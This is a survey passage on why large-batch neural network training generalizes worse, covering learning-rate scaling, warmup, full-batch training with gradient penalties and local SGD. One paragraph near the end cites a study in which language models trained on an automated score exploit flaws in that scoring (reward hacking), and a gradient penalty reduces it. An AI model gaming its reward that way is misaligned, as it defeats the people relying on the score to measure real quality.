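In most of the comparisons so far, the large-batch network made fewer updates than the small-batch one, took steps that were too small for its batch size, or both. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, corrected these settings one after another until almost none of the large-batch gap was left. They concluded that the gap comes from too few updates and not from large batches as such.

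### Matching the number of updates

Hoffer and colleagues trained six image classifiers, three of which came from Keskar and colleagues' experiments. Small batches had 128 images (256 for one network) and large batches had 4,096. They started with large-batch runs that kept the small-batch learning rate and number of epochs, then made three changes, keeping each one as they added the next:

- They multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the increase in batch size. Going from 128 to 4,096 is a 32-fold increase, so the learning rate rose about 5.7 times.
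- They split each large batch into sub-batches of 128 images and computed the mean and variance for batch normalization separately in each, a method they called ghost batch normalization. The gradient was still an average over all 4,096 images.
- They stretched the training schedule by the ratio of the batch sizes, so that 10 epochs became 320. The large-batch network then made as many updates as the small-batch one, including as many at the high initial learning rate.

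The table gives the percentage of validation images (images held out from training) that each network classified correctly.

| Network and data | Small batch | Large batch | Higher learning rate | Ghost normalization added | Equal updates added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.27 | 97.05 | 97.55 | 97.60 | 98.53 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 87.80 | 83.95 | 86.15 | 86.40 | 88.20 |
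| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83 | 86.10 | 89.30 | 90.50 | 93.07 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30 | 84.10 | 88.60 | 91.50 | 93.03 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.25 | 51.50 | 57.38 | 57.50 | 63.20 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70 | 68.15 | 69.05 | 71.20 | 73.57 |

The higher learning rate closed roughly half the gap in most of the networks without extra computation. Ghost normalization made a large difference to VGG and the wide ResNet but little to the two shallow networks or the MNIST network. When trained for the same number of updates as the small-batch networks, the large-batch networks did slightly better in five cases and 0.13 points worse in the sixth.

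The last step requires much more computation. A network that makes the same number of updates with batches 32 times larger processes 32 times as many images, and it finishes no sooner even with unlimited processors. Hoffer and colleagues acknowledged that they had explained the gap without showing that large batches could save time. Shallue and colleagues pointed out that the extra passes over the data may also have helped the large-batch networks.

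Hoffer and colleagues found that a plateau in the loss is a poor test of whether a network has finished training. Continuing at the high initial learning rate improved the final network even when validation error had been flat for a long time. The benefit appeared only later, when they lowered the learning rate and the error dropped sharply. A shortage of updates could therefore still explain the gap that Keskar and colleagues found, even though they trained until the loss stopped improving.

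They explained this by comparing training to a random walk over rough ground. The distance between the current weights and the starting weights grew with the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 updates added only about as much distance as going from 100 to 1,000. A walker slows down in this way when it must cross ever higher barriers to get farther from its start. If good minima lie far from the starting weights, a network trained with a thirty-second as many updates may never reach them.

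This explanation assumes that flat minima give better predictions, which the experiments in the previous section called into question. Hoffer and colleagues also noted that later work by Soudry and others showed the same logarithmic growth in logistic regression, a simple model whose loss has no barriers. The accuracies in the table do not depend on the random-walk account.

### Why the learning rate should rise with the batch size

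Making more updates is one remedy for a shortage of updates. Making each update larger is another, and a short calculation shows how much larger. Suppose training makes k updates with a learning rate of η, on k small batches of equal size. If gⱼ(w) is the average gradient of batch j at weights w, the weights end up at:

w_k = w₀ − η · [ g₀(w₀) + g₁(w₁) + … + gₖ₋₁(wₖ₋₁) ]

One update on all the same examples, with a learning rate of R, gives:

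w′ = w₀ − R · (1/k) · [ g₀(w₀) + g₁(w₀) + … + gₖ₋₁(w₀) ]

The two sums differ only in where the gradients are computed. If the gradients change little over the k small updates, the sums are nearly equal, and the weights end up nearly the same when R = kη. Setting R = kη is the linear scaling rule, which multiplies the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. Goyal and colleagues gave this derivation and called its assumption strong.

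The assumption fails when the steps are large relative to the curvature of the loss. As in the earlier stability calculation, each update multiplies a weight's distance from a minimum by 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature. The table compares 32 small updates with one update at 32 times the learning rate, for a weight that starts at 1.

| ηh | After 32 small updates | After one large update |
|---|---|---|
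| 0.001 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| 0.01 | 0.725 | 0.680 |
| 0.05 | 0.194 | −0.600 |
| 0.1 | 0.034 | −2.200 |

The two methods agree in the first row. In the third, the large update overshoots the minimum at zero, and in the fourth it ends farther from the minimum than it started. Small-batch training is stable in all four rows. The linear rule therefore works only up to a limit, which depends on the sharpest direction of the loss during training.

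### The ratio of learning rate to batch size

The linear rule also keeps the noise the same. The next table shows how the weight from the earlier noise example (true gradient 0.1, standard deviation 1 for single examples) changes as training processes 8,192 examples, assuming the true gradient stays constant.

| Batch size | Updates | Learning rate | Learning rate / batch size | Average movement | Standard deviation of movement |
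|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 64 | 0.1 | 0.00078 | 0.64 | 0.071 |
| 8,192 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.000012 | 0.01 | 0.0011 |
| 8,192 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.000098 | 0.08 | 0.0088 |
| 8,192 | 1 | 6.4 | 0.00078 | 0.64 | 0.071 |

If the learning rate is unchanged, the large batch moves the weight 1/64 as far, with 1/64 of the noise. Multiplying the learning rate by 64 restores both. In general, with learning rate η and batch size B, processing N examples moves the weight by N(η/B) times the gradient, with a standard deviation of √N · (η/B) times that of a single example's gradient. Both quantities depend on η and B only through the ratio η/B.

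Near a minimum, each update pulls the weight toward it by an amount proportional to the learning rate η and adds noise with a variance proportional to η²/B, where B is the batch size. The two effects balance when the weight's variance around the minimum is proportional to η/B. Doubling both the batch size and the learning rate leaves this variance about the same, while doubling only the batch size halves it.

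The square-root rule of Hoffer and colleagues corresponds to the row with a learning rate of 0.8. The noise in that row, 0.0088, is lower than the noise that training at a batch size of 128 accumulates over 8,192 examples, but it equals the noise in a single update at that batch size. Because their rule keeps the noise per update constant, it suits comparisons with equal numbers of updates. The linear rule suits comparisons with equal epochs, since it keeps the noise per example constant. Hoffer and colleagues argued that the average gradient is so much smaller than the noise that its contribution to each step is negligible. They also found that linear scaling worked less well on CIFAR-10.

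### Why Adam needs a square root

The usual rule for Adam is also a square root, for a different reason. As He and colleagues set out in their survey, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares, and updates each weight by:

w_new = w − η · m / √(v + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The average squared gradient v is approximately g² + σ²/B, where g is the true gradient and σ is the standard deviation of single-example gradients. When noise dominates, √v is close to σ/√B. A larger batch makes the denominator smaller, so Adam already takes longer steps.

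Suppose g is 0.001 and σ is 1. At a batch size of 100, √v is about 0.1, so the average step is 0.001/0.1, or 0.01 times the learning rate. At a batch size of 1,600, √v is about 0.025, so the average step is 0.04 times the learning rate. Adam has made the step 4 times longer, but each update now has to replace 16 small-batch updates. Multiplying the learning rate by 4, the square root of 16, makes up the difference.

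This argument covers many ordinary cases, but it no longer applies once the batch is so large that the gradient exceeds the noise, because √v then depends mainly on g and stops shrinking. According to Shallue and colleagues, Keskar and colleagues kept Adam's learning rate the same for both batch sizes. The square-root rule would have multiplied it by about 4.4 when the batch grew from 256 to 5,000 photographs.

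### ImageNet with a slow start

Goyal and colleagues tested the linear rule by training ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, for 90 epochs on the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet. Their baseline used a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1. With a batch size of 8,192, the rule raises the learning rate to 3.2, and the number of updates falls from about 450,000 to about 14,000.

A learning rate of 3.2 causes problems at the start of training, when the weights and gradients are changing fast and the rule's assumption is least likely to hold. They began at 0.1 and raised the learning rate by the same small amount at every update until it reached 3.2 after five epochs. This is called gradual warmup. They also tried holding the learning rate at 0.1 for five epochs and then jumping to 3.2. The errors in the table are averages of five runs, measured on ImageNet's validation images.

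| Batch size | Learning rate | Start of training | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | No warmup | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 | No warmup | 41.67% |
| 8,192 | 0.57 (square-root rule) | Gradual warmup | 26.22% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear rule) | No warmup | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear rule) | Five epochs at 0.1, then a jump | 25.88% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear rule) | Gradual warmup | 23.74% |
| 16,384 | 6.4 (linear rule) | Gradual warmup | 24.79% |

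With an unadjusted learning rate, the gap was 18 points. The linear rule with gradual warmup reduced it to 0.14 points, about the size of the variation between runs. This training used only 1/32 as many updates as the baseline, so sufficiently larger steps can make up for fewer updates, at least up to this batch size.

Based on the training errors, Goyal and colleagues attributed the less successful runs to difficulties in training, not overfitting. Without warmup, the large-batch network's training error was about 2.1 points above the baseline, more than enough to account for its 1.2 extra points of validation error. With gradual warmup, the training curves for batch sizes of 256 and 8,192 were nearly identical after about 20 epochs. The curve for 16,384 stayed apart from the curve for 256 throughout, and training diverged above 65,536.

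The useful limit on batch size did not grow with the amount of data. With 6.8 million training photographs instead of 1.28 million, error still began to rise noticeably above 8,192. Networks trained with batches of up to 8,192 were equally good starting points for learning to find and outline objects in photographs, while those trained at 16,384 were slightly worse.

Other researchers soon passed this limit. *Scale out for large minibatch SGD* (2017) reports 75.3% accuracy for ResNet-50 at a batch size of about 32,000, matching the original network, and 74% at about 64,000. But linear scaling is less reliable for some network designs. *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (2017) reports that it lowered the accuracy of AlexNet, an older image classifier, by about one point at a batch size of 1,000 and made training diverge above 2,000. It worked much better in networks with batch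 normalization.

### Retuning at every batch size

A rule that starts from settings tuned for small batches may still favour small batches. Shallue and colleagues instead searched for the best settings separately at each batch size. They usually tried 100 combinations of learning rate, momentum and, for some networks, the schedule for lowering the learning rate. Momentum adds a fading sum of earlier gradients to each update. If momentum is set to 0.9, each gradient eventually contributes about ten times as much as it would without momentum, so the effective learning rate is about ten times the nominal one.

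They trained 168,160 networks on 35 combinations of network, data and training algorithm, and counted the updates needed to reach a chosen error on new data. Doubling the batch size at first halved the number of updates, then reduced it by less, and eventually didn't reduce it at all. Depending on the task, the halving stopped at batch sizes from 16 to 8,192, and the reductions ended at batch sizes between about 512 and 65,536. A larger batch never needed more updates than a smaller one.

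This pattern explains why comparisons with equal epochs so often find a gap. Suppose that doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates needed by a quarter instead of a half. The larger batch then needs one and a half times as many epochs. It will look worse if training stops after the original number of epochs, although with enough processors it could have reached the same error in three quarters of the time.

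The training algorithm can also change the limit. *Revisiting Small Batch Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) found that ResNet-50 was most accurate on ImageNet at batch sizes of 16 to 64, and that a small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 declined above 16. Shallue and colleagues repeated part of the CIFAR-10 work. Each doubling of the batch size halved the number of updates needed up to a batch size of 16 with plain SGD, and up to 256 with a form of momentum.

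The best effective learning rate usually rose with batch size, but it sometimes fell, and it did not consistently follow the linear or the square-root rule. For one language model, raising the momentum while keeping or lowering the learning rate worked best. Shallue and colleagues therefore advised retuning everything whenever the batch size changes, and suggested that fixed rules had caused many of the gaps in earlier studies.

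They found no evidence that larger batches necessarily harm performance on new data. In the most direct test, they trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, for up to 25 hours per combination of settings to get close to the best achievable error. The remaining differences between batch sizes were small enough to be due to chance. However, both datasets are easy, and on ImageNet, batches larger than 16,384 reached the 25% target error only with the label smoothing described earlier.

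Their method also selects the best of many runs, so it shows that good large-batch settings exist, but not that someone with time for three or four attempts would find them. With a fixed number of epochs, the range of settings that trained quickly narrowed as the batch size grew. They tested SGD with and without momentum, but not Adam.

### Gaps measured at a fixed learning rate

Oyedotun, Papadopoulos and Aouada (2022), in *A New Perspective for Understanding Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Networks*, dispute that researchers have closed the gap. In their experiments, error on new data rose with batch size for every network and dataset they tested. The largest increase was from 28.0% at a batch size of 64 to 39.2% at 2,048, for a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100.

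Oyedotun and colleagues started every run at a learning rate of 0.1 and trained for the same number of epochs at each batch size. The ResNet made about 156,000 updates with the small batches and 5,000 with the large ones, and the ratio of learning rate to batch size fell by a factor of 32. Its training error rose from 0.6% with the small batches to 7.1% with the large ones, so training was clearly unfinished. The researchers blame poor optimization, not overfitting. Their results agree with the earlier diagnosis, but their experiments do not test its remedies.

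They propose a different cause for the poor optimization. A layer's outputs for one batch form a matrix with a column for each example, and as columns are added, some become almost exact combinations of others. The matrix's smallest singular value then gets close to zero. In a random matrix with 1,000 rows, it falls from about 30 with 10 columns to 0.02 with 1,000. They found more very small singular values at larger batch sizes, where training losses were also higher. But a matrix with more columns tends to have more small singular values whatever the network has learned, so the correlation is weak evidence that small singular values made training harder.

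Another of their experiments suggests that large batches do no lasting damage. They started training a small network on Fashion-MNIST with batches of 4,096 to 24,576 images, then switched to batches of 128. The final error was between 7.5% and 7.9%, compared with 7.7% for batches of 128 throughout.

Critics' main objection to the claimed solutions is that researchers improved large-batch training without giving small-batch networks the same improvements. Ghost normalization, for example, can also help at small batch sizes. This objection applies only weakly to Hoffer and colleagues, whose small-batch networks mostly used batches of 128 and so already normalized over as many images as the ghost sub-batches. Goyal and colleagues tried half and double the learning rate at a batch size of 256 and found neither better. Neither study used obviously poor settings for its small-batch networks, but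 a stronger small-batch baseline might still reopen a gap.

Tyagi and Wang (2026) report a much larger drop in *Tula*. AlexNet's accuracy on CalTech101, a collection of about 9,000 images, fell from 82% at a batch size of 128 to 37% at 2,048. They present this as an example of the known tendency of models trained with large batches to do worse on new data.

They do not list separate settings for that comparison. Their general setup starts AlexNet at a single learning rate, 0.01, and lowers it tenfold after 25, 50 and 75 epochs. They test learning-rate scaling later as a separate method. They therefore appear not to have rescaled the learning rate or matched the number of updates here. With so few images, an epoch has 71 updates at a batch size of 128 and 5 at 2,048. The small-batch network would have made almost 1,800 updates before the first drop in learning rate, and the large-batch network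 about 125. One would expect a fall to 37% from a network that has barely trained, so it is little evidence of how batch size affects a fully trained one.

Their later tests show how much the accuracy depends on the training method. These are AlexNet's accuracies at three batch sizes:

| Batch size | Ordinary training | Linear scaling with warmup | Tula's gradient scaling | Post-local SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
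| 256 | 80.6% | 83.4% | 84.4% | 85.1% |
| 512 | 72.8% | 72.3% | 83.0% | 86.0% |
| 1,024 | 62.6% | 32.7% | 81.2% | 85.7% |

Tula's gradient scaling enlarges the gradients of individual weights by at most the square root of the increase in batch size, except when the gradients are changing quickly. At a batch size of 1,024, this scaling recovered almost all the lost accuracy. In post-local SGD, after the first few epochs, the devices train separately between merges, and accuracy did not fall.

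Linear scaling made the results much worse at a batch size of 1,024. The short warmup may be part of the reason, since five epochs on a dataset this small is only about 45 updates, compared with almost 800 in the ImageNet experiment. In *Tula*, Tyagi and Wang also got poor results with linear scaling when they trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. At a batch size of 4,096, they report 70.1% accuracy with the same learning rate that gave Goyal and colleagues 76.4%, even though they say they count a ResNet-50 answer as correct if the right label is among its top five. Some other difference between the two setups must explain the gap, and one candidate is weight decay, which was five times stronger in *Tula*.

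### A gap that more updates did not close

*The Limit of the Batch Size* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence for a lasting gap. You, Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with batches of 819,200 photographs, 64% of the training set, so 90 epochs contained only 141 updates. Ordinary training did no better than guessing, and warmup and a tuned learning rate raised accuracy to 4.6%. Switching to LARS, which scales each layer's step by the ratio of the size of its weights to the size of its gradient, raised it to 19%.

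They then trained for longer, as Hoffer and colleagues had recommended. Accuracy reached about 70% after 1,200 epochs but hardly changed between 3,000 and 10,000, and the best result was 71.8%. A network trained with batches of about 32,000 had reached 76.7% in 90 epochs.

At 141 updates per 90 epochs, 10,000 epochs give about 15,700 updates, compared with about 3,500 for the network with batches of 32,000. The network with the larger batch had more than four times as many updates and over a hundred times as many passes through the data, but still finished five points behind. A shortage of updates therefore cannot explain the gap. Matching the 450,000 updates of a network with batches of 256 would take almost 290,000 epochs. Nobody has tried this, but the plateau after 3,000 epochs gives little reason to expect it would help.

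You et al. also tried batches of about 256,000 and fell short of their target after 500 epochs. That result is less informative because the network had received only about 2,400 updates, fewer than the network trained with batches of 32,000.

They suggest that very large batches have an inherent disadvantage on new data. One possible reason is the loss of gradient noise. At the same learning rate, the variance of this noise is almost 70 times lower with a batch of 819,200 images than with one of 32,000, and a learning rate high enough to make up for the difference would make training unstable. Smith and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, in which the largest batch held a third of the training images, is consistent with this explanation. But You and colleagues define a "huge" batch as one that existing training methods cannot handle in the usual number of epochs. Better training methods alone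 had already raised that limit for ResNet-50 from about 8,000 images in 2017 to about 64,000 in 2019.

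## Training on the whole dataset at every step

Lost gradient noise may explain the gap that You and colleagues could not close with more training. When the batch is the entire training set, every update uses the exact gradient, so there is no sampling noise. In *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained a network this way that predicted as well as one trained with small batches, which shows that good predictions don't require this noise.

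The small-batch baseline was a ResNet-18 trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs with batches of 128. Each epoch had 390 full batches, for a total of 117,000 updates. With momentum, weight decay, and random flips and shifts of the images, the model reached 95.70% validation accuracy.

Each update used the gradient averaged over all 50,000 images. Batch normalization still used blocks of 128 images, but each image stayed in the same block throughout training, so the normalization added no randomness.

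### Longer training and shorter steps

The table shows what happened as they added each ingredient.

| Training | Updates | Training loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 128 | 117,000 | 0.0017 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, baseline settings | 300 | 0.521 | 75.42% |
| Longer training | 3,000 | 0.035 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 0.0017 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty and doubled learning rate added | 3,000 | 0.0016 | 95.54% |
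| Same, with the penalty on smaller blocks | 3,000 | 0.0016 | 95.68% |

The first full-batch network had clearly not finished training. Geiping and colleagues trained the next one for 3,000 updates, which meant ten times as many passes through the data as the baseline but 39 times fewer updates. They raised the learning rate to 0.4 over the first 400 updates, then slowly lowered it to 0.1. The linear scaling rule would have given a learning rate of 39, and the square-root rule about 2. Even at 0.4, the loss repeatedly spiked and recovered.

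Gradient clipping reduced the damage from these jumps. Whenever the gradient, treated as one long vector, was longer than 0.25, clipping shrank it to that length without changing its direction. In small-batch training, clipping mostly limits the effect of an occasional unusual batch. Here every step uses the whole dataset as its batch, so clipping only shortens the step wherever the loss is steep.

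After clipping, the full-batch network had the same training loss as the small-batch one but was still almost two points less accurate, so unfinished training could not explain the rest of the gap.

Adding random noise to the full gradient did not reliably improve accuracy. In runs of 300 updates, one simple kind of noise lowered accuracy from 75% to 61%, and another raised it to 79%. These runs suggest that the kind of noise matters, but they were too short to rule out a benefit from noise in longer training.

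### The hidden penalty in small-batch training

Small batches also affect training in a way that does not depend on randomness. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that SGD acts on average as if its loss also penalized large gradients on individual batches.

An epoch of two batches is enough to see why. Let g₁ and g₂ be the batches' gradients at the starting weights w₀, and H₁ and H₂ their Hessians. The first update moves the weights by −ηg₁, which changes the second batch's gradient to about g₂ − ηH₂g₁. After both updates, the weights are at:

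w₂ ≈ w₀ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁

If the batches come in the opposite order, the last term is η²H₁g₂. Averaging the two orders and applying the product rule gives:

average w₂ ≈ w₀ − η(g₁ + g₂) + (η²/2)∇(g₁·g₂)

The product g₁·g₂ is large when both gradients point the same way, so the last term moves the weights toward values where the batches' gradients align.

Now suppose that training instead follows the full loss downhill in infinitely small steps, with the same total learning rate of 2η. To the same accuracy, it ends at:

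w₀ − η(g₁ + g₂) + (η²/2)∇(g₁·g₂) + (η²/4)∇(|g₁|² + |g₂|²)

The final term pushes the weights toward larger batch gradients, and SGD lacks it. Compared with smooth descent, SGD therefore has an extra push toward smaller ones. It behaves like smooth descent on a modified loss:

L(w) + (η/4) · average over batches of |∇L_batch(w)|²

The same result holds for any number of batches. The average squared gradient equals the square of the full gradient plus the variance of the batch gradients around it. For example, if two batches have gradients of 3 and −3 for some weight, the full gradient is zero and full-batch descent doesn't move that weight. But the average square is 9, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the penalty is 0.225. With gradients of 0.1 and −0.1, the penalty would be 0.00025.

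The variance part is roughly proportional to η/B and vanishes when the batch is the whole dataset, leaving only a penalty on the full gradient. Barrett and Dherin (2020) had already derived this penalty for full-batch descent in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*. It is small near a minimum, where the full gradient is close to zero even if the gradients of individual batches differ widely.

The strength of gradient noise also depends on η/B, so changing the batch size alone cannot separate the effects of the noise and the penalty. Smith, Dherin and colleagues separated them by taking several smaller steps on each batch before drawing the next. For the same total step, this leaves the noise almost unchanged but weakens the penalty. With 16 steps per batch, the best test accuracy of a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.5% to 88.8%. In another test, they trained at a very low learning rate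 and added the penalty explicitly. The best penalty coefficient was 1/64, the same as the best learning rate for ordinary training, as the formula predicts.

The derivation assumes that the learning rate times the number of updates per epoch is small. In Geiping and colleagues' baseline, that product reaches 0.1 × 390 = 39, so the formula is only a rough guide.

The optimizer also matters. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) finds that momentum adds its own penalties on both the full gradient and the noise variance. Adam's memory of past gradients can instead favour sharper regions. A longer memory of squared gradients makes this worse with large batches, but with small batches the noise can reverse the effect.

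### Adding the penalty by hand

Geiping and colleagues added the missing penalty to the full-batch loss. They computed it on fixed blocks of 128 images, which they never reshuffled, so it involved no random sampling.

Minimizing a penalty on the gradient requires second derivatives, which are expensive. They used a shortcut for each block: compute the gradient g, move the weights a distance of 0.01 along it, and compute the gradient again. If ε is the number that multiplies g in that small move, then:

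[g(w + εg) − g(w)] / ε ≈ Hg = ½∇|g|²

This takes one extra pass through the network and its gradients. A run on eight processors took about 3¼ hours, compared with almost 9 hours using exact second derivatives.

At the original learning rate, the penalty raised accuracy from 93.85% to 94.70%. Doubling the learning rate to 0.8 raised accuracy further, to 95.54%, and computing the penalty on blocks of 32 gave 95.68% (95.67% in the paper's conclusion). The higher learning rate helped only when the penalty was used. Removing the clipping lowered accuracy to 91.08% in a single run.

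This experiment largely answers the objection that researchers improve large-batch training without making the same changes to small-batch training. Adding the penalty to the small-batch baseline raised its accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%, which is within the variation between runs. This is expected if small-batch training already has a similar penalty built in.

The recipe also worked on other convolutional networks. Two larger ResNets and a DenseNet slightly outperformed their small-batch versions without any changes to the settings. VGG-16 needed a looser clipping limit and scored half a point below its small-batch version.

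The penalty is closely related to sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). With the shortcut, each block's contribution mixes its ordinary gradient with the gradient SAM would use for that block. But applying SAM to the full-batch gradient gave an average accuracy of only 69%, with large differences between runs. The penalty's benefit may come from computing it on small blocks.

### Removing the remaining randomness

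The random flips and shifts still changed the images from one epoch to the next, which left some noise in the full-batch gradient. Geiping and colleagues removed this last source of noise in two ways. They first trained on the original images without augmentation. They then trained on a fixed set of 500,000 images, made before training began, with ten randomly altered versions of each original.

| Training | Original images | Tenfold fixed images |
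|---|---|---|
| Small batches, standard settings | 84.32% | 95.20% |
| Small batches, tuned learning rate | 90.07% | Not reported |
| Full batch, longer training only | Not reported | 88.44% |
| Full batch, clipping and penalty | 89.17% | 95.11% |

On the original images, the tuned small-batch network, whose learning rate had been doubled, was 0.9 points more accurate than the full-batch network. This is the fairer comparison, but the full-batch network kept its settings from the earlier experiments, so further tuning might have narrowed the difference.

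On the tenfold data, the two methods performed almost equally, though both full-batch figures come from single runs. Longer training alone left a gap of almost seven points. The full-batch network's improvement from 89% to 95% came from having more varied images, since the images no longer changed during training.

### What the counterexample leaves open

One such network is enough to refute the claim that good generalization requires gradient noise. It does not show that noise is useless. Nor does it show that small-batch training succeeds because of its hidden penalty, since two methods can reach the same accuracy for different reasons. Geiping and colleagues also point out that full-batch descent may behave chaotically, in which case statistical models could still describe it well.

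The method takes far more computation than small-batch training. On the dataset enlarged tenfold, 3,000 updates require gradients for 1.5 billion images, compared with 15 million for the small-batch network, and the penalty roughly doubles the work. On ImageNet, 3,000 full-batch updates would mean 3,000 epochs instead of the usual 90.

Geiping and colleagues did not test adversarial robustness. They plotted the loss along a random direction through the weights, and it looked about as flat around the final full-batch network as around the small-batch one, but this is weak evidence about robustness.

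They also used only CIFAR-10. Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*, tested the penalty on four datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They compared batches of 128 and 5,120, using the larger size in place of the full dataset to save compute, and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. The last column shows a variant of the penalty that draws labels from the network's own predictions instead of using the correct labels.

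| Data | Small batch | Large batch | Large batch with penalty | With penalty on predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.33% | 90.00% | 91.98% | 91.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.01% | 66.45% | 70.22% | 71.19% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 39.64% | 27.71% | 37.78% | 40.25% |
| SVHN | 93.69% | 90.37% | 92.77% | 93.72% |

The ordinary penalty closed most of the gap on every dataset, and the variant closed all of it on three. These networks used blocks of 128 images for the penalty. With blocks of 2,560, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 64.23%, lower than with no penalty. Large-batch training can apparently work without random sampling, but the penalty still has to measure gradients on small groups of images.

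Novack and colleagues also warn against relying on CIFAR-10 and name Geiping and colleagues' paper as one that does. When they held every large-batch step to a fixed length, accuracy came within a quarter of a percentage point of small-batch training on CIFAR-10 but stayed more than four points behind on CIFAR-100. Clipping also controls step length, so its large benefit on CIFAR-10 might shrink on harder datasets.

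### Why the penalty might help

Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025), in *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent*, explain the benefit by asking how much a solution would change if the training data had been slightly different. Disagreement between different examples' gradients estimates this change. A solution that depends on a few unusual examples tends to have high disagreement, so the penalty steers training away from it.

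One experiment used a two-dimensional toy problem with a good minimum and a spurious one that arose from the random choice of training examples. The spurious minimum was deeper and wider in the training loss, so a bias toward flat minima would have led to it. SGD still settled in the good one. Its test loss averaged 5.3 across many starting points, compared with about 11 or more for full-batch descent and for descent with noise unrelated to the data. Adding a related penalty to small-batch training also lowered the test loss of a small network on Fashion-MNIST, but training took 2.2 times as long.

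Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, offer another explanation of why small batches lead to flatter regions. Their explanation does not require small steps, but it accounts for flatness better than for accuracy. They measure the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. In their experiments, the average across batches rose to about 2/η, the stability limit described earlier, and stayed there at every batch size. The maximum curvature of the full loss was lower, and it decreased as the batch size decreased.

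*Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Johannsen, 2026) cites a full-batch network's 32.7% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 as evidence that noise is critical, but the result mainly shows unfinished training. The network trained on only 5,000 images for about 80 updates, at a learning rate of 0.001, and classified just 36.7% of its training images correctly.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) applies the explicit penalty, with the same kind of shortcut, to language models that learn from an automated score. Such models sometimes raise their score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The penalty reduced this behaviour and gave better results than the usual method of keeping the model close to its starting point. The experiments do not compare full-batch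 and small-batch training, but they show that the penalty can be useful even when training already contains noise.

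## Parallel workers that train separately between merges

In synchronous data parallelism, more devices usually mean a larger batch, so a poor result could come from the batch size or from the parallelism. Local SGD helps separate the two because many workers train at once while each uses small batches.

### How local SGD works

All K workers start from the same weights and then repeat a cycle:

1. Each worker draws a small batch from its own share of the data and updates its own copy of the weights.
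2. It makes H such updates without communicating.
3. The workers average their K sets of weights, and each continues from the average.

If the workers merge after every step (H = 1) and use plain SGD, this is the same as synchronous training. If they never merged, they would end up as an ensemble of K different networks.

Suppose 16 workers use batches of 128 images and train for 300 epochs on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. Together they process 15 million images. The table gives approximate counts, assuming each worker sends one message per merge.

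| Method | Successive updates to each copy | Merges | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, batch size 2,048 | 7,320 | 7,320 | 117,000 |
| Synchronous, 8 accumulated passes, batch size 16,384 | 915 | 915 | 14,600 |
| Local SGD, H = 8 | 7,320 | 915 | 14,600 |

Local SGD sends an eighth as many messages as synchronous training at a batch size of 2,048, but each copy of the model gets 7,320 updates. Accumulating gradients reduces messages by the same amount, but the model gets only 915 updates.

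*Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (Stich, 2018) proved that on convex problems, where the loss has no separate local minima, local SGD needs about as many gradients as synchronous training. It can also reduce the number of merges by a factor of up to the square root of the number of updates. *Is Local SGD Better than Minibatch SGD?* (2020) compared local SGD with synchronous training that used the same computation and communication, and found that local SGD did at least as well in some cases and worse in others.

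The two methods can also reach different solutions. If the loss is L and worker k's weight differs from the workers' average w̄ by δₖ, their average gradient is:

(1/K) · Σ L′(w̄ + δₖ) ≈ L′(w̄) + ½ · L‴(w̄) · (1/K) · Σ δₖ²

The last term is the rate at which the curvature L″ changes, times half the workers' average squared distance from w̄. It pushes the weights toward lower curvature. Synchronous training lacks this term because its copies never separate.

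Gu (2023), in *Why (and When) does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?*, derives a similar effect for local SGD, which in the long run can reduce sharpness faster than ordinary SGD. In Gu's experiments, local SGD gave better test accuracy only when the learning rate was small and training was long enough.

### Local updates on image classifiers

Lin, Patel and colleagues (2018), in *Don't Use Large Mini-Batches, Use Local SGD*, ran the 16-worker case above with ResNet-20, a small image classifier. They tuned the learning rate for the synchronous runs and averaged three runs of each method. They also tried post-local SGD, which trains synchronously until the learning rate first drops, halfway through training, and then switches to local updates.

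| Training | Images per merge | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 2,048 | 92.5% |
| Synchronous | 16,384 | 76.3% |
| Synchronous, larger batch in second half | 2,048, then 16,384 | 92.0% |
| Local SGD, H = 8 | 16,384 | 92.0% |
| Post-local SGD, H = 8 | 2,048, then 16,384 | 92.9% |

Local SGD beat synchronous training by almost 16 points when both processed 16,384 images per merge, but the synchronous network had made only 915 updates and was probably undertrained. With 2,048 images per merge, synchronous training made as many updates as each local SGD copy. Compared with that run, local SGD was half a point worse and post-local SGD was 0.4 points better.

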